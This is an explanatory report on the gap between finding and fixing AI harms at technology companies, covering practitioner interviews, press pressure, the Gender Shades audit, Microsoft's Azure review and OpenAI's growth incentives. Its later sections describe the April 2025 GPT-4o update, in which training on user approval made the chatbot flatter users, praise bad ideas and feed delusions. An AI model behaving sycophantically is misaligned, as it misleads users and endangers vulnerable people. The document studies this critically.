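*Minimum Viable Ethics* reports a similar gap between finding a problem and solving it. It draws on 2023 interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. They had much more control over measuring harms than over reducing them, because measuring a harm does not commit a product team to anything, while fixing it may conflict with the team's other goals. One participant had helped add a fairness measure to the company's standard testing platform, but said that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. An applied scientist who joined a major project three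 months before its launch was told that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had clear ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

### Turning a concern into a business case

People without authority have to persuade, and they have become quite skilled at it. Suppose a developer finds that her company's voice assistant often mishears people with a particular accent. She thinks this is unfair, but the product manager is under pressure to launch.

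The developer might begin by changing her vocabulary. "Kate", whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, hardly ever used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams because she considered them loaded. She learned each team's jargon and told people she was there to help them make a better product. The developer could likewise say that the assistant has a high error rate for some users. This is true, and engineers are unlikely to take it as an accusation.

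Next she needs to find out which metric the product manager has to improve, and estimate how the errors affect it. Suppose the metric is monthly users, and the product has 10 million. If 20% of them have the accent and the errors drive away a tenth of that group, the company loses 200,000 users, or 2% of the total, which a product manager will notice. A participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* complained that ethical arguments usually lack this kind of force because they can't promise to add 20% to a team's main metric by the end of the quarter.

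Finally, she should ask for something the team can do in the time it has. One participant in the same study had learned that most teams would not think about ethics until late in development, and so concentrated on measures they could still apply then. Others arranged with product teams to spread the fixes over several releases. The developer might ask for a small improvement before launch and new training data afterwards, but she would then have to make sure that the team followed through on the new data.

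Some developers cite a staff shortage instead. Widder and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was working on facial identification, which determines who is in a picture. He expected border guards and the police to use it, and could not think of a use without ethical problems. He wanted to switch to facial verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. When he raised his worries about bias and surveillance, he also pointed out that the team was understaffed and that verification would be easier to build. His managers agreed to the change.

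This kind of translation works on managers who do not share the developer's values, and it does not require anyone to admit wrongdoing. The people with the accent benefit equally from a better assistant, whatever the company's reason for improving it. An interviewee in the same study said that "ethics wins" were really about marketing and came when the incentives happened to align. Developers can also appeal to companies' worries about embarrassing material coming out, which Wang and colleagues' participants described.

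But the business case depends on facts that have little to do with how badly the product serves people. If only 2% of the assistant's users had the accent, the same errors would drive away 20,000 people, or 0.2% of all users. The errors would be just as bad for each of them, but the business case for fixing the errors would be a tenth as strong. It would be weaker still if these users had no other assistant to switch to, because they would stay and put up with the errors.

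Participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* could get things done by describing ethics as product quality, preparation for regulation or a response to a crisis. Concerns that fitted none of these descriptions rarely became a priority. The ethics teams also chose projects partly to win support, favouring widely used products and easy fixes. With so few staff this was sensible, and it probably helped more people than choosing at random would have. But it also made the teams likely to put off addressing serious harms to small groups.

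An appeal to customers has a similar weakness, because people who cannot use a product are unlikely to be among the customers asking for improvements. A developer of virtual reality software told Widder and colleagues that she had suggested offering a range of skin colours and letting people use the product with one hand, as a well-known competitor did. Her team replied that nobody had asked for it.

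A translated concern can also lose its force when circumstances change. If the facial recognition researcher's employer hires more engineers, the staffing argument no longer applies, but the worries about police and border guards remain. Translation also helps little with the broadest concerns. The payday lender's employee, for example, could hardly have described closing the company as an improvement in quality.

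Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often appealed to long-term profit and reputation to win their leaders' support. They also warn, citing several studies, that relying too heavily on profit can turn responsible AI into a branding exercise. Some companies adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, and practitioners said arguments about profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. Demand from particular customers seems to be a somewhat firmer basis for support. In two of the studies, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. Practitioners also appealed to existing and expected regulation, which justified the work without relying on anyone's ethical commitment.

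### Is this just how organisations set priorities?

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, the applied scientist who had three months before the launch was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should make the final decision, because a model also has to benefit its users and run at a reasonable cost. The scientist saw the job as making sure that managers understood the ethical measurements. Several other participants also saw their role as providing information, and did not believe they had the background to decide what a product should do.

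This view has considerable merit. Everyone in a company wants more engineers and more time, and an ethics worker who has to make a case for them is much like someone who wants faster servers. A person who has found one harm may not know what it would cost to fix or how many people would benefit from an earlier launch. Ethical concerns and proposed solutions can also be mistaken. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to make a model fair by deleting information about people's sex, although a model can often infer it from other data. More than 120 of the studies in their review found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise for it. Some concerns therefore go nowhere because nobody knows how to resolve them, and better incentives would help only if they led the company to train or hire people who could.

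This is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a much weaker reason to accept only evidence about revenue or user numbers, as James's company apparently did. A manager can't compare two projects fairly without considering how each affects people outside the company. Otherwise, the company has in effect decided in advance to ignore harm to those people unless it also costs the company money.

Not every concern has to compete in this way. Participants in the study by Ali and colleagues contrasted AI ethics with privacy and security, which already had formal checks. A few said their employers had begun to treat AI ethics similarly. At these companies, product teams had to assess a product's likely impact at the start of development, and any product that counted as a "sensitive use" then needed a committee's approval. Only a small minority of the 25 participants had experience of such a process,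 but most of those who did liked it.

Some of the companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had also made an ethics review part of their release procedure. Reviewers ranked problems by how much harm they might do, required teams to make essential changes before launch, and gave lower priority to changes that would take longer. The reviews strengthened ethics workers' position in negotiations, even though product teams still owned the products. This suggests that the disagreement is less about whether ethical concerns should compete for resources than about who sets the priorities and by what criteria.

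### How general is the pattern?

The low priority of responsible AI work is among the best documented findings in this field. Deng and colleagues found it in more than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed, including studies from 2019 and 2025. Practitioners in many of the studies had to fit their checks into timetables and budgets that product teams had set, so they had time for only a superficial look at a model's biases. Leaders often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even more trouble than large companies, because many were struggling to survive and had no team for this work.

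Many research groups, using different methods over more than five years, have reported this finding, so it is unlikely to depend on whom Ali and colleagues managed to interview. But the number of studies does not show how many concerns companies ignore. Researchers who ask about obstacles will hear about them, and a paper that mentions low priority may be describing one team or a whole company.

The review found considerable progress beyond the dedicated roles mentioned earlier. In some of the early studies, companies had told staff to avoid or respond to public calamities rather than look for harmful biases. By 2024 and 2025, more companies had formal policies, compulsory checklists and internal audits, and some had steering committees to oversee the work. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

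At some companies, the targets by which managers judge individual employees now include good documentation of how a model performs. Earlier studies found that people mostly did this work on their own initiative and for little reward. But documenting a harm well doesn't necessarily reduce it, and practitioners in several studies worried that their procedures were turning into box-ticking because they had too little time to do them properly. That would be the second kind of decoupling, in which everyone follows the policy but the product doesn't change.

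Deng and colleagues stopped collecting studies in August 2025, and most of the studies covered older systems that make predictions or classify things. They call for research on generative AI and on frontier labs, where the pace of work and the stakes may create different pressures. Applying the pattern to those labs is therefore an extrapolation. It is reasonable for launch deadlines, but these studies are not enough to show whether it holds.

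Survey results are somewhat more encouraging than interview results. In August 2024 and January 2025, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025, *Who Speaks for Ethics?*) surveyed 217 people who worked on many kinds of software, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Only the 123 who said their employer's software raised ethical issues answered the questions about what they could do. Some skipped a question, so the totals vary.

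| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that their opinions on ethical issues were valued | 75 of 123 | 61% |
| Could rarely or never intervene when they noticed an issue | 30 of 121 | 25% |
| Rarely or never gave senior colleagues their view | 23 of 122 | 19% |
| Said their view rarely or never influenced the final product | 31 of 116 | 27% |

About a quarter of these people described themselves as largely powerless, so most did not. The engineers who answered the call from Widder and colleagues had probably had worse experiences than average. But Olson and colleagues did not ask how serious the issues were or how much of the business those issues called into question, so someone who often gets bugs fixed but has never challenged a product could truthfully report a lot of influence.

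The survey also offers some support for what the interviews suggest about deadlines. Of 180 people who said what mattered most in developing new features, 103 chose high standards of quality, an option that included safety and accessibility. Another 22 chose meeting deadlines and 25 chose satisfying investors, and 14 people in each of these two groups said this priority interfered with considering ethical issues. Both groups reported significantly more interference than people who chose quality. However, the groups are small, and people unhappy with their employer may be more likely to say both that it cares mainly about deadlines and that it neglects ethics.

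Women were more likely than men to say that their employer valued their opinions on ethical issues, and Black respondents were more likely to say so than white ones. This is surprising, since ethics workers from marginalised groups told Ali and colleagues that speaking up was especially risky for them. Where the respondents lived may explain the result. The two largest groups were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, and 72 of the respondents were South African. Olson and colleagues suggest that South African companies give employees more of a say, partly because of Ubuntu, a philosophy of communal responsibility. That is possible, but their data cannot separate the effects of country, race and gender.

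People who often shared their views with senior colleagues were more likely to say that those views changed the product. Speaking up may give people influence, or people may stop speaking up once they learn that nobody listens. If the second explanation is even partly right, managers who ignore ethical concerns will gradually hear fewer of them and may conclude that their products have few problems.

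## What does fear of bad press make companies do?

When staff have stopped reporting problems, managers may first hear of one from a journalist. Wang and colleagues asked their 16 participants, from 13 companies, what had led these companies to put more effort into responsible AI. Ten participants were scientists or engineers, four were managers or executives, and two worked on products. All 16 described fear of bad press as a major motive. Of the other motives, they cited regulation most often.

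However, the participants were describing what they believed had influenced their bosses. An engineer who wins an argument by pointing to a scandal may not know what else the executive had in mind. The researchers also asked mainly about past successes, so they probably heard less about companies that did nothing after the same headlines. Two of the three researchers worked for a company in the responsible AI business, which may gain if other firms take the subject seriously.

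### How a headline becomes an argument

Six participants said it was useful to have a ready list of other companies' public failures. One, at a large electronics company, said pointing to these failures was "the most effective thing". A few mentioned the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases where AI systems went wrong. Such a list helps persuade a manager who thinks her team has its product under control, because the companies on the list often thought the same. It also lets a developer describe a danger without accusing a colleague. In the earlier model, a scandal at one company can raise another company's estimate of its own expected loss.

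Press coverage may also lead to lawsuits. The participant who feared that a weak case could bring out embarrassing documents thought that more press coverage of a problem made someone more likely to sue over it, even if no law clearly applied. Only one of the 16 participants made this argument, so it is hard to say how common the fear is.

A scandal can also hurt the executive who approved the product. A participant at a small software firm said that executives worry about "personal brand risk" as well as the risk to the company and to their jobs. An executive who expects the press to name her has a selfish reason for caution that a product manager with a launch target may lack.

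Seven participants said that publicity about companies that had mistreated or disbanded their responsible AI teams had encouraged other companies to set themselves apart. One thought it was easier to compete with richer companies on responsibility than on generative AI. But another warned that nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough, so "you don't have to do much" to demonstrate it.

Good press seemed to motivate companies very little. The one notable exception was a public ethics award, which the winning organisation felt it had to live up to. Wang and colleagues suggest creating more such rewards, but note that comparable labels, such as Fair Trade, have proved open to ethics washing. A company that is harmed a lot by criticism and gains little from praise may do best to attract no attention at all.

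### Why some companies keep quiet

The social media company that kept silent about its responsible AI work was also afraid to implement anything that would make the work visible, according to the participant who worked there.

Fear of bad press could affect which solutions a company chooses. Suppose a platform finds that its software wrongly removes many posts written in one dialect. It could quietly retrain the software, or it could retrain it and also tell people why it removed their posts and let them appeal. The second option would help people whose posts the retrained software still wrongly removed. But it would also give journalists a record of mistakes to count and a promise to hold the company to. A company that feared criticism more than it cared about the errors might only retrain the software.

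When a company keeps quiet about its work for fear of bad press, outsiders cannot check that work and other companies cannot copy it. The same fear can lead a company to hold back research about its own products.

Wang and colleagues want journalists to work with experts who can tell serious efforts from superficial ones, and to be less harsh on honest attempts that fail. That seems sensible, but it is hard to do from outside, especially when companies reveal little. More forgiving coverage would also be easier for companies to exploit. Two participants worried less about insincerity because they had seen public gestures lead to real work. One said that performance can "open space for more performance of it". For instance, an employee can quote a company's promise back to the executive who made it.

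Publicity also affects which concerns get resources. A participant at a large manufacturer said that fairness and privacy were already well known, so it was easy to get support for bias tests and privacy assessments, but that things got "a little murkier" with accountability, transparency and effects on workers. Other factors probably contribute too. The law protects privacy, and engineers have established ways to test for bias, but it is much less clear what a test for "labour impacts" would measure.

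Still, attention to a topic tends to attract more attention. Another participant described outside consultants who based their advice to companies on what they expected to matter in future. Since nobody knows this, the consultants relied on what the public was already talking about, and their clients then worked on those topics. Public interest can also fade. One participant thought responsible AI was already less fashionable than it had been.

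### What happened after a public audit

A better test of the participants' belief is whether products change after bad publicity. In May 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies people in photographs as male or female. *Gender Shades*, their audit, used photographs of parliamentarians with a fairly even mix of sexes and skin types. All three programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

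The auditors sent the companies their paper, with no company names in it, on 19 December 2017. A *New York Times* article made the results public on 9 February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

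| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

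All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Error rates fell most for women with darker skin, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM was the fastest, releasing its new version 66 days after receiving the paper and only two weeks after the newspaper article. It had probably started work before the public heard anything, because it knew that publication was coming.

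These are large improvements, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weak. Nobody had tested those two companies' software on the same photographs in 2017, so it may have been improving just as fast as the others'. The researchers also chose only two companies for comparison, and not at random. They picked Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first audit, and Amazon because police were using its software.

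The study also can't show whether the companies acted because they were embarrassed or because they learned something new. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, so it very likely influenced them. But it also told them about a fault they may not have known they had, and a confidential letter might have been enough. Researchers could test this by auditing a larger group of companies, telling all of them their results and publishing only half. Megvii seemed the least responsive of the three, at least in the English-language sources the researchers checked, yet it closed about as much of its gap as either of the others, which is a small piece of evidence that public statements are a poor guide here.

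The conditions were also unusually favourable. Anyone could buy access to the software and test it, and the audit covered several competitors, so each had reason to worry about falling behind the others. The problem was a bug, in Widder and colleagues' terms, and fixing it did not mean sacrificing quality, because reducing the errors on darker-skinned women also reduced total errors.

Fixing one publicised error doesn't necessarily fix related ones. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When checking whether two pictures showed the same person, the algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. This suggests that the wider industry had not solved the underlying problem. It doesn't show that the systems from the companies in *Gender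 Shades* had become less accurate, because that study tested a different task.

A company can also improve its reported results more than its product. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it was 17% in the second audit. IBM had counted only cases where its software was at least 99% confident. One of its efforts to deal with bias also created a new ethical problem. To collect more varied faces, IBM built a dataset from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to have their pictures used for face recognition.

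Many critics objected to police use of face recognition, however accurate it was. The companies corrected the errors within seven months of the audit's publication but took more than two years to act on this objection. In June 2020, after large protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its technology for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not allow police use until there was a federal law.

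### Microsoft and the Israeli military

None of Wang and colleagues' interviewees mentioned employee protests. Microsoft staff had objected for months to the Israeli military's use of the company's products before the company restricted that use. The timing gives some idea of what press coverage added to the staff's objections.

The staff's objections were tied to press coverage. According to AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), the news agency and the *Guardian* had reported earlier that year that Israel's defence ministry was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, in the war in Gaza. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that employees and the public had raised concerns about such reports in recent months. It had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to find further facts. After interviewing dozens of employees and reading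 documents, the reviewers found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's products to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service.

On 6 August the *Guardian* published a much more specific story, a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. It reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft opened a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the article contained "additional and precise allegations". Workers, former employees and local activists also set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters that month, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

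Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, announced the first results to employees on 25 September, 50 days after the article. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

Smith thanked the *Guardian* and explained that its sources outside the company had information Microsoft could not obtain itself, because Microsoft does not look at customers' data in this kind of investigation. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* (2025) includes an extract in which the *Guardian* described the decision as a direct result of its own investigation.

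On this account, the press supplied facts rather than pressure, which is partly convincing. A cloud company that read its customers' files whenever someone accused them of wrongdoing would soon lose customers, including many with good reasons for secrecy. The May review had also looked mainly for harm to people in Gaza, while the August article described a particular unit and the kind of data it stored.

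But Microsoft then found its evidence in its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without needing to open the ministry's files. At least some of these records must have existed in May, when the first review concluded that the ministry was complying with the terms of service. The reviewers presumably learned from the article where to look. The article also made finding nothing much riskier, since the *Guardian* might have published more proof afterwards. The public record does not show how much each of these factors, or the continuing protests, mattered.

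Microsoft's response was also narrower than the protesters wanted. The company stopped specific services that might support mass surveillance, but Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. A year later, KIRO 7 reported that the organisers still wanted Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military. As with individual engineers' concerns, an objection to one use of a product got further than an objection to having the customer at all.

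The investigation led to some lasting changes. In June 2026 Microsoft declared it complete and promised stricter checks before signing contracts related to national security, as well as periodic reviews of customers in high-risk conflict zones. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* (2026) reports that staff will also get new ways to raise concerns, including anonymously, about how customers use the technology. If these channels work, Microsoft may learn about similar cases from its own staff instead of from the press.

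It is too early to know whether they will, and Microsoft did not tell outsiders everything it had learned. In May 2026 the digital rights group EFF and several other organisations asked it to publish the investigation's findings. Reports soon followed that Microsoft had dismissed the head of its Israeli business, and EFF complained that the public had to infer whether the two were connected. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out that the final report did not mention staff departures in Israel, and that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data.

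### What does a scandal cost?

Companies fear bad press, but there is little solid evidence about how much money they lose when an AI product harms someone and the public finds out. Wang and colleagues cite older research suggesting that protests and heavy press coverage can be particularly effective at changing companies when they affect share prices. They did not measure this in their own interviews, and Buolamwini and Raji measured errors rather than sales.

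Economists usually approach such questions with an event study. They use the rest of the market's movement that day to estimate how the company's shares would have moved without the news, and treat the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the effect of the news. If the shares fell by 3% when a fall of 1% was expected, the estimated effect is a loss of 2%.

Share prices work badly for measuring what a scandal costs the largest technology companies. Suppose a scandal will cost a $3 trillion company $1 billion. Its shares should fall by about 0.03%, which nobody could detect if they typically move by 1.5% a day for unrelated reasons. Averaging over many scandals reduces the noise, but it would take about 8,000 of this size to distinguish the effect reliably from zero. For a company worth $3 billion, the same loss would wipe out a third of its value and be obvious at once.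 Evidence from small companies may therefore be a poor guide to the large ones that sell most of the world's AI.

Timing also makes it harder to judge a scandal's harm from a company's share price. A story about a harmful product may appear on the same day as a rival's launch, or after months of rumours that investors have already taken into account. A small change in price would not show that the scandal was harmless, because lost trust among staff or regulators can take years to affect profits.

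Managers have to make decisions without knowing how much bad press will hurt the company, so they act on how much they expect to lose. If they overestimate the losses, fear of the press leads them to protect people more than the actual losses would justify. This protection may not last, because an executive who has watched several competitors go through scandals without losing many customers has good reason to become less afraid.

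### The harms that seldom make the news

A single screenshot of a chatbot insulting a user can become a news story. The screening tool that marks down qualified job applicants is harder to expose. If it rejects 60% of the qualified applicants from one group and 50% from another, a journalist who spoke to ten rejected applicants could not tell that anything was wrong. To be reasonably confident that the difference was not due to chance, she would need records for about 200 qualified applicants from each group and an independent way of judging who was qualified. The employer and the software company may have this information, but they have little reason to share it.

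There is also no particular day on which a gradual harm becomes news. If the screening tool has worked the same way for six years, reporters have no new event to cover. A published study can create one, as *Gender Shades* did, but somebody has to pay for the study and have access to the product.

Technical harms are hard to explain to readers and easy for a company to dispute. IBM's two error rates are a fairly simple example, but readers must still understand confidence thresholds to see why 3.5% and 17% could both be correct. Few newspapers can afford a reporter with the time to work this out. Wang and colleagues worry that journalism is losing funding just as companies' behaviour has come to depend on it.

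Incident lists tend to have the same gaps. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that sorts news stories about AI into incidents, in which someone came to harm, and hazards, in which someone might have. In its entry for the phone call story, *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), the OECD bases its classification on what the articles report. A harm that no journalist has covered is unlikely to appear in the monitor. A developer who wants a precedent to show her manager will therefore find one more easily for the kinds of harm that companies already fear.

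Firms that sell only to businesses or governments are even harder to observe. The public can't try their products and may not know their names. If a bank's software treats borrowers unfairly, reporters will probably name the bank but may overlook the company that wrote the software. The bank could then pressure its supplier, but only if it learns that the software was at fault. Deng and colleagues found that about 80% of the studies they reviewed included participants from the United States, so researchers know much less about firms in countries where journalists have less freedom to investigate.

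Sometimes a supplier cannot see what its customer is doing. In its May 2025 statement, Microsoft said it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on a government cloud provided by other companies. Its reviews covered neither. If someone is using Microsoft's software on those systems to harm people, the company will probably learn of it only if someone with inside knowledge speaks up.

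## How does the need for revenue and growth shape product decisions?

Managers face bad press only occasionally, but they can see every day how many people use their product. At a company that sells a chatbot to the public, those figures influence which version engineers release and how much money investors provide.

### Where a chatbot's income comes from

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: personal subscriptions, business customers, developers who pay based on how much they use its models, and advertising. All four depend on people coming back. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel every month. The average subscriber then stays for ten months and pays $200. Cutting cancellations to 5% doubles both, to twenty months and $400. Free users matter too, because some later subscribe and others see ads.

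Heavy use can increase income from some of these sources but not others. A subscriber who chats for six hours a day pays the same flat fee as one who chats for ten minutes, but costs the company far more in computing power. With advertising, each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad.

OpenAI has needed growth badly. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had signed deals worth up to $1.4 trillion for data centres and chips, and might be unable to pay for them if rivals kept taking its customers. *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (Bloomberg, 2026) summarises a later *Journal* report that OpenAI had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and several monthly sales targets in 2026. The later report also said that too many subscribers were cancelling.

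*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how usage became a target at OpenAI, drawing on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said it was controversial when the company began in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, because researchers cared more about whether a demonstration was impressive. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure. A spokesperson said OpenAI watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

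Frequent use is often a sign that a chatbot is useful, since people stop using tools that don't help them. But usage figures don't distinguish people who return because the chatbot was useful from people who have become dependent on it. In late 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people recruited to use it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the harm, since lonely people may simply talk to a chatbot more, but it does show that the most active users could be the ones doing worst.

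### When approval rewards flattery

An AI model is sycophantic if it puts people's approval above everything else, usually by flattering or agreeing with them. A company can train a model to do this by accident. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour therefore depends on how much weight each signal gets.

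Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a weak business idea. The table gives invented scores for an honest reply and a flattering one.

| Invented scores | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal (is the answer correct and helpful?) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User approval | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Total if approval counts for 30% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Total if approval counts for 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

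Training favours the honest reply until user approval counts for 40% of the total score, and the flattering reply after that. The engineers may still believe that honesty matters more, and both signals are as accurate as before. The only change is that the engineers have given more weight to approval, which is easy to collect from millions of people.

A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results, can miss serious harm to a few people. If a new version pleases most users slightly but badly harms one in a thousand, its average score will probably rise. The test may also end before the harm appears, because a delusion can take weeks to develop.

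### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI updated it regularly. Engineers made many candidates for the April update and chose a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day.

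OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before OpenAI releases an update, experienced staff also talk to the model to judge how it behaves, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this update felt slightly off. Under OpenAI's published guidelines, the model was supposed to avoid sycophancy, but the release procedure didn't include a test for it, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers had to weigh good scores against a few experts' impressions, and they released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI has since called this the wrong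 decision.

OpenAI's account makes the warning sound vaguer than three of its employees remember it. The company wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But the employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection.

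OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising terrible ideas. The update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised as a possible danger to mental health. Late on Sunday, to reduce the worst effects quickly, staff changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

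Honest error explains OpenAI's launch of the flattering ChatGPT update better than a deliberate choice of profit over safety does. The company withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had overruled its own testers, an admission that is credible because it was embarrassing. Commercial pressure still made this error more likely. Managers had come to treat users' approval and daily return as evidence of quality, so a flattering model looked better to them. An update that made ChatGPT too blunt would probably have failed the A/B test.

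The choice of replacement is harder to excuse as an error. OpenAI went back to its version from late March, known internally as GG, because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Yet Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Managers apparently knew that GG was sycophantic, though less so than the version it replaced, but not how much harm it might do. They seem to have accepted that risk to keep benefits that were much easier to measure.

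### Engagement and wellbeing after the rollback

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that it put engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o. The company says nobody yet knows how far AI causes such crises, or whether these people would have become ill anyway. The cases alone can't settle this, because many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have a crisis in any given month even without it.

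However, some of the risk was known in advance. In 2020, policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested an earlier OpenAI model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI's staff were then debating whether to let Replika, an app that offers chatbot friends, use the company's technology. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told the *Times* that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests show that OpenAI knew a model could give dangerous answers to vulnerable people, but not that the managers who approved HH expected it to encourage delusions.

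People who worked on GPT-4o told the *Journal* that some staff had warned that relying too much on user feedback could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using the feedback because it worked so well. One said it raised the number of daily users by a "wow" amount, not just a statistically significant one.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and was more likely to challenge delusions. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could still miss harmful patterns in long conversations. But many users thought GPT-5 was cold, and some paying subscribers felt they had lost a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

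After the release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 560,000 people. In October, the company updated GPT-5 and said the update had led to 65% fewer answers that broke its mental health guidelines. The same month, Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

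Altman declared a "code red" in December. In his memo, as Low's reprint describes it, he asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include the feedback behind the April episode. He believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) adds that he delayed other work, including advertising. He was therefore willing to postpone a new source of income to make ChatGPT more popular.

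OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing, and aims for "healthy engagement". The October goal and the December memo were plainly commercial, but neither proves that managers accepted more harm in return for growth. A faster and more reliable chatbot would also attract more daily users, and one of the executives pushing for growth wanted those improvements. To judge whether managers made that trade, outsiders would need to know whether the company measured users' wellbeing as carefully as their visits, and what it did when the two conflicted.

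### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which it justified in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) as a way to let more people use its tools with fewer limits or without paying. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) connects Altman's change of mind to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

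OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to American adults on 9 February. They appeared on the free version and the $8-a-month Go subscription, but not on more expensive plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers could see totals such as views and clicks, but not anyone's conversations. OpenAI kept ads away from subjects such as health and politics, and from users it believed were under 18. People on the free version could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

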